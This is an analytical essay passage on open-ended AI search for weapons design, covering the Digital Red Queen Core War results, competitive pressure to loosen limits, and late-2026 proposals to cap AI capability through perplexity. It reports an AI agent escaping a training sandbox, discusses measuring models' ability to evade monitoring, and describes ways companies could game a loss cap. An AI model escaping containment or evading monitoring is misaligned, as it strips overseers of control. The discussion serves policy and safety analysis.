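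In the main experiment, the search began with one human-written program and evolved a second to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The team repeated the experiment from 96 different starting programs and tested the winners against 317 human-written programs that the search had not used. The average share they beat or tied with rose from round to round. One strong example, which the researchers picked to show what the method can do, beat 80% of the human-written programs outright.

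Making each new program face many earlier champions also reduced cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. There were 77% fewer of these cycles when the new program had to face as many as ten past champions instead of only the latest.

The experiment supports changing targets but doesn't isolate their effect. Each round started with all the earlier champions in its archive, so later programs benefited from more search as well as more varied opponents. A fairer test would use the same total amount of search against one fixed opponent. The evidence for the archive is stronger. When the team put every program into a single square, so that only the best survived, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

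Digital Red Queen is less clearly open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense. The winners' behaviour changed less and less as the rounds went on. This was partly to be expected, since each new opponent matters less as the number of opponents grows. More surprisingly, searches that started from different programs drifted towards similar behaviour, although their code stayed as varied as before. The drift was weak and visible only across many runs, but an observer watching the programs fight would still have found less and less that was new.

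### The case for openness

Supporters of open-ended design can argue that nobody can foresee the best designs, and that a search with a fixed objective will miss them because it discards the intermediate designs that lead to them. They can then conclude that a machine confined to a fixed task will find less than one left to explore.

The first premise is well supported, at least in games. AlphaGo's most famous move against the champion Lee Sedol broke a rule that players learn as children. Dharna and colleagues quote one of AlphaGo's developers recalling that experts thought its operator had made a mistake. Not every field has such surprises. For example, the best shape for a simple bracket may be one that any good engineer would draw.

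To support the second premise, Hughes and colleagues cite POET, a program that evolved simulated landscapes together with the agents that had to cross them. POET occasionally moved an agent from one landscape to another. Some agents eventually crossed terrain that agents could not master when researchers trained them on it directly, because they had learned the necessary skills on other landscapes.

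POET and the Core War experiment support keeping varied designs, which is a smaller change than giving up a fixed objective. Both searches used a score, and in Core War the rule for winning was the same in every round. An engineer could keep varied designs as stepping stones and still fix the purpose of the search in advance.

The conclusion's use of "confined" is also too loose, because it covers both limits on which designs a program may consider and limits on what it may do to the world. Only the first kind necessarily prevents discoveries, as the quantilizer's trusted set does. Core War programs are written in an artificial language that runs only on a simulated machine, and the search still found good ones. The argument is strong against narrow searches, but it gives very little reason to reject enforced limits on access to networks, money or weapons.

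### Rivals with looser limits

Competition may push people to loosen limits they would prefer to keep. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tools, which only advise, will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. If so, a company or army that stays with tools will fall behind one that uses agents, and everyone will feel pressure to switch.

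One reply is that a system gains most of its intelligence by learning to predict large amounts of fixed data, which does not require it to be an agent. On this view, tools and agents will specialise instead of one replacing the other. Developers train today's leading models first to predict text and then through trial and error.

The essay is also about agents, which need not be open-ended. An agent can carry out one fixed task, and a tool can run an open-ended search and return a list of results. Applying the argument to weapons requires showing that looser limits would bring a military advantage that outweighs their drawbacks.

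Suppose two armies each decide whether to loosen the limits on their weapons. An army that does so alone gains 3 points and its rival loses 3. If both do it, the advantage cancels out. An army that loosens its limits also loses c points to accidents. When c is 1, each army does better by loosening whatever the other does (2 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −3 if it doesn't). Both therefore loosen and end up at −1, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. When c is more than 3, each army does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

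Competition favours looser limits only if accidents do little enough harm. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby in the middle of a war, so the harm was evidently too great. There may be more pressure to loosen limits on design software, because a bad design does almost no harm if an engineer rejects it.

Even where the competitive argument correctly predicts what rivals will do, it does not show that they are wise to do it. In the example with c = 1, both armies would benefit from agreeing to hold back if each could check that the other was complying.

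### Harms that nobody listed

The main argument against open-ended design, like the argument for it, starts from the premise that nobody can foresee what a search will produce. If so, nobody can list in advance the harms its products might do.

This follows closely from the formal definition. A safety test written at time t can draw only on the first t products. In a novel series, for any given product, there is always a later one that an observer who knows only those t products would predict less well. Studying more products helps, but the test then has to change too, and people may already be using the new product by then.

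Some limits can cover an unforeseen design, so the argument goes too far if it means that none can. Limits on effects, such as where a machine can go or how much power it can draw, will often hold for new designs. A geofence, for example, restricts a drone whether or not anyone expected its wing shape. A check that compares each product with a list of known dangers is much weaker, because the most original designs are the least likely to be on the list.

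Checking also takes time. To measure how well one Core War program did against all 317 human-written opponents, Kumar and colleagues had to run 317 simulations of 80,000 steps each, or about 25 million steps in all. They tried to predict the result from the program's code instead, and the best predictor accounted for 46% of the variation between programs. Such predictions could help decide which programs to test first, but they would be a poor basis for approving a weapon.

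If a search produces 1,000 designs a day and engineers can examine 10, there will be 29,700 unexamined designs after 30 days. If the engineers examined only the designs with the highest scores, they would be relying on the same scores they were trying to check.

Many of these warnings come from people who want open-ended AI. Hughes and colleagues write that such systems often have no clear objective for people to correct, and that they are "increasingly unpredictable by design". They list specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation among the dangers, and say that researchers should not try to build a powerful system with such problems. For other safety risks, they cite a 2020 paper by Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman. Clune has contributed to the field himself, having helped invent MAP-Elites.

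Hughes and colleagues hope that safety and usefulness will go together. By their definition, a system is open-ended to people only while its products are learnable to them, so a system whose products people can no longer understand has failed at its task. Keeping those products understandable is a reasonable aim for designers, but an army could keep using a weapon that its engineers no longer understood for as long as it kept winning.

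### Predictable to one side and surprising to the other

Armies want their equipment to be predictable, so that crews can rely on it and commanders know where it will strike. They also want to surprise the enemy. Ideally, a weapon would be thoroughly familiar to an army's own crews and new to the enemy, so the two aims can be compatible, even though the first seems to favour limits on design and the second open-ended search.

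A search program can find a design before a war that will surprise the enemy, while training and testing make the weapon familiar to its users. For Lenat's 1981 fleet, Eurisko finished its search before the tournament, and the fleet surprised the other players without having to change during a battle.

The surprise of a new weapon wears off, however, because the enemy will start to adapt after seeing it used a few times. The army will then want another new design, and if the enemy adapts quickly, there will be less time to test each one. A weapon that keeps learning during the war would avoid the delay of a redesign, but its own crews would find it harder to predict.

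The Core War results suggest another limit on surprise. If independent searches tend towards similar behaviour, two armies with similar simulators might arrive at similar tactics, and each would recognise the other's. This is only a guess, because the tendency was weak even in Core War, and real armies differ in equipment, aims and geography.

### Open search followed by a fixed design

One compromise is to let a program search freely inside a simulator, then choose a design, stop changing it and test it. The search has no way to act on the outside world, and the finished weapon does not learn. The stent project used much the same arrangement.

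The compromise deals well with the risk that a weapon will change its behaviour in the field, but less well with differences between the simulator and reality. A search for unusual designs will tend to produce designs for which nobody has checked the simulator against reality, and its archive may include several that work in simulation only because the simulator omits the same force.

The search is also harder to contain in some systems than in others. A Core War program can't escape because an ordinary computer can't run its language. An AI agent that writes ordinary code has no such barrier, so its developers have to rely on permissions and network settings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed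 environment meant to contain it.

A design can also be harmful as information alone, like MegaSyn's list of molecules, and a thief could copy an archive of weapon designs. An open-ended search increases this risk because it keeps hundreds of different designs, while an optimiser might keep only one.

Frequent software updates cause problems for this compromise, as they do for legal reviews. An army whose enemy has learned to counter its drones will want to update them within a week. If commanders get enough exemptions from full testing, the fixed design could gradually become the learning weapon it was meant to replace.

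### Whether to cap capability

Another possibility is to limit how capable AI systems become, whatever people use them for. In late 2026, leaders of the two best-known American AI companies publicly discussed how to do this.

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of its training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at place i in a text of n words, then

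loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

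In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI may exceed people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Hughes and colleagues had a similar worry about products that people can no longer learn from.

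Altman and Brockman also made the competitive argument in reverse. Constantin reports their view that cautious companies will be left behind without shared rules, and that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The education technologist Stephen Downes dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only when there is evidence of safety is still a limit. But it is a fair criticism of the proposal, which did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

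Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to teach it to write code and solve problems. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

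| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. A cap on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

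Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The disagreement with Pachocki is smaller than some headlines suggest, because Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" from the start and acknowledged that perplexity does not account for progress outside pretraining.

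Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a perplexity cap despite its faults. One way to cheat would be to build a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the cap. If someone stole these methods or a company broke the agreement, AI could improve very quickly.

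The best available estimate of how much a cap would slow progress comes from models that anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability rose about 52% as fast among such models with the same perplexity as it did among the best of them overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap would therefore, at most, roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Companies under a cap would also probably put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

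These figures also test a 2024 prediction by Hughes and colleagues that training on fixed data would soon stop bringing large improvements and that AI would need to learn from experience. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 support the claim about experience, but the claim about fixed data looks wrong so far, since Larsen and colleagues describe the recent improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss as a remarkable acceleration.

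A cap would restrict the most capable general models but would not limit how people use other models for weapons, and the missile programmers in Yemen did not need a model beyond human understanding. It also would not measure what a search adds to a model. GPT-4.1 mini had the same perplexity throughout the Core War experiment, and the same score on any test of the model alone. Its unaided programs beat fewer than 2 in 100 human ones, while the best program from the search beat 80 in 100. To learn what such a system can do, an inspector would have to test the model together with its archive, its simulator and as much computing time as its owners can afford.
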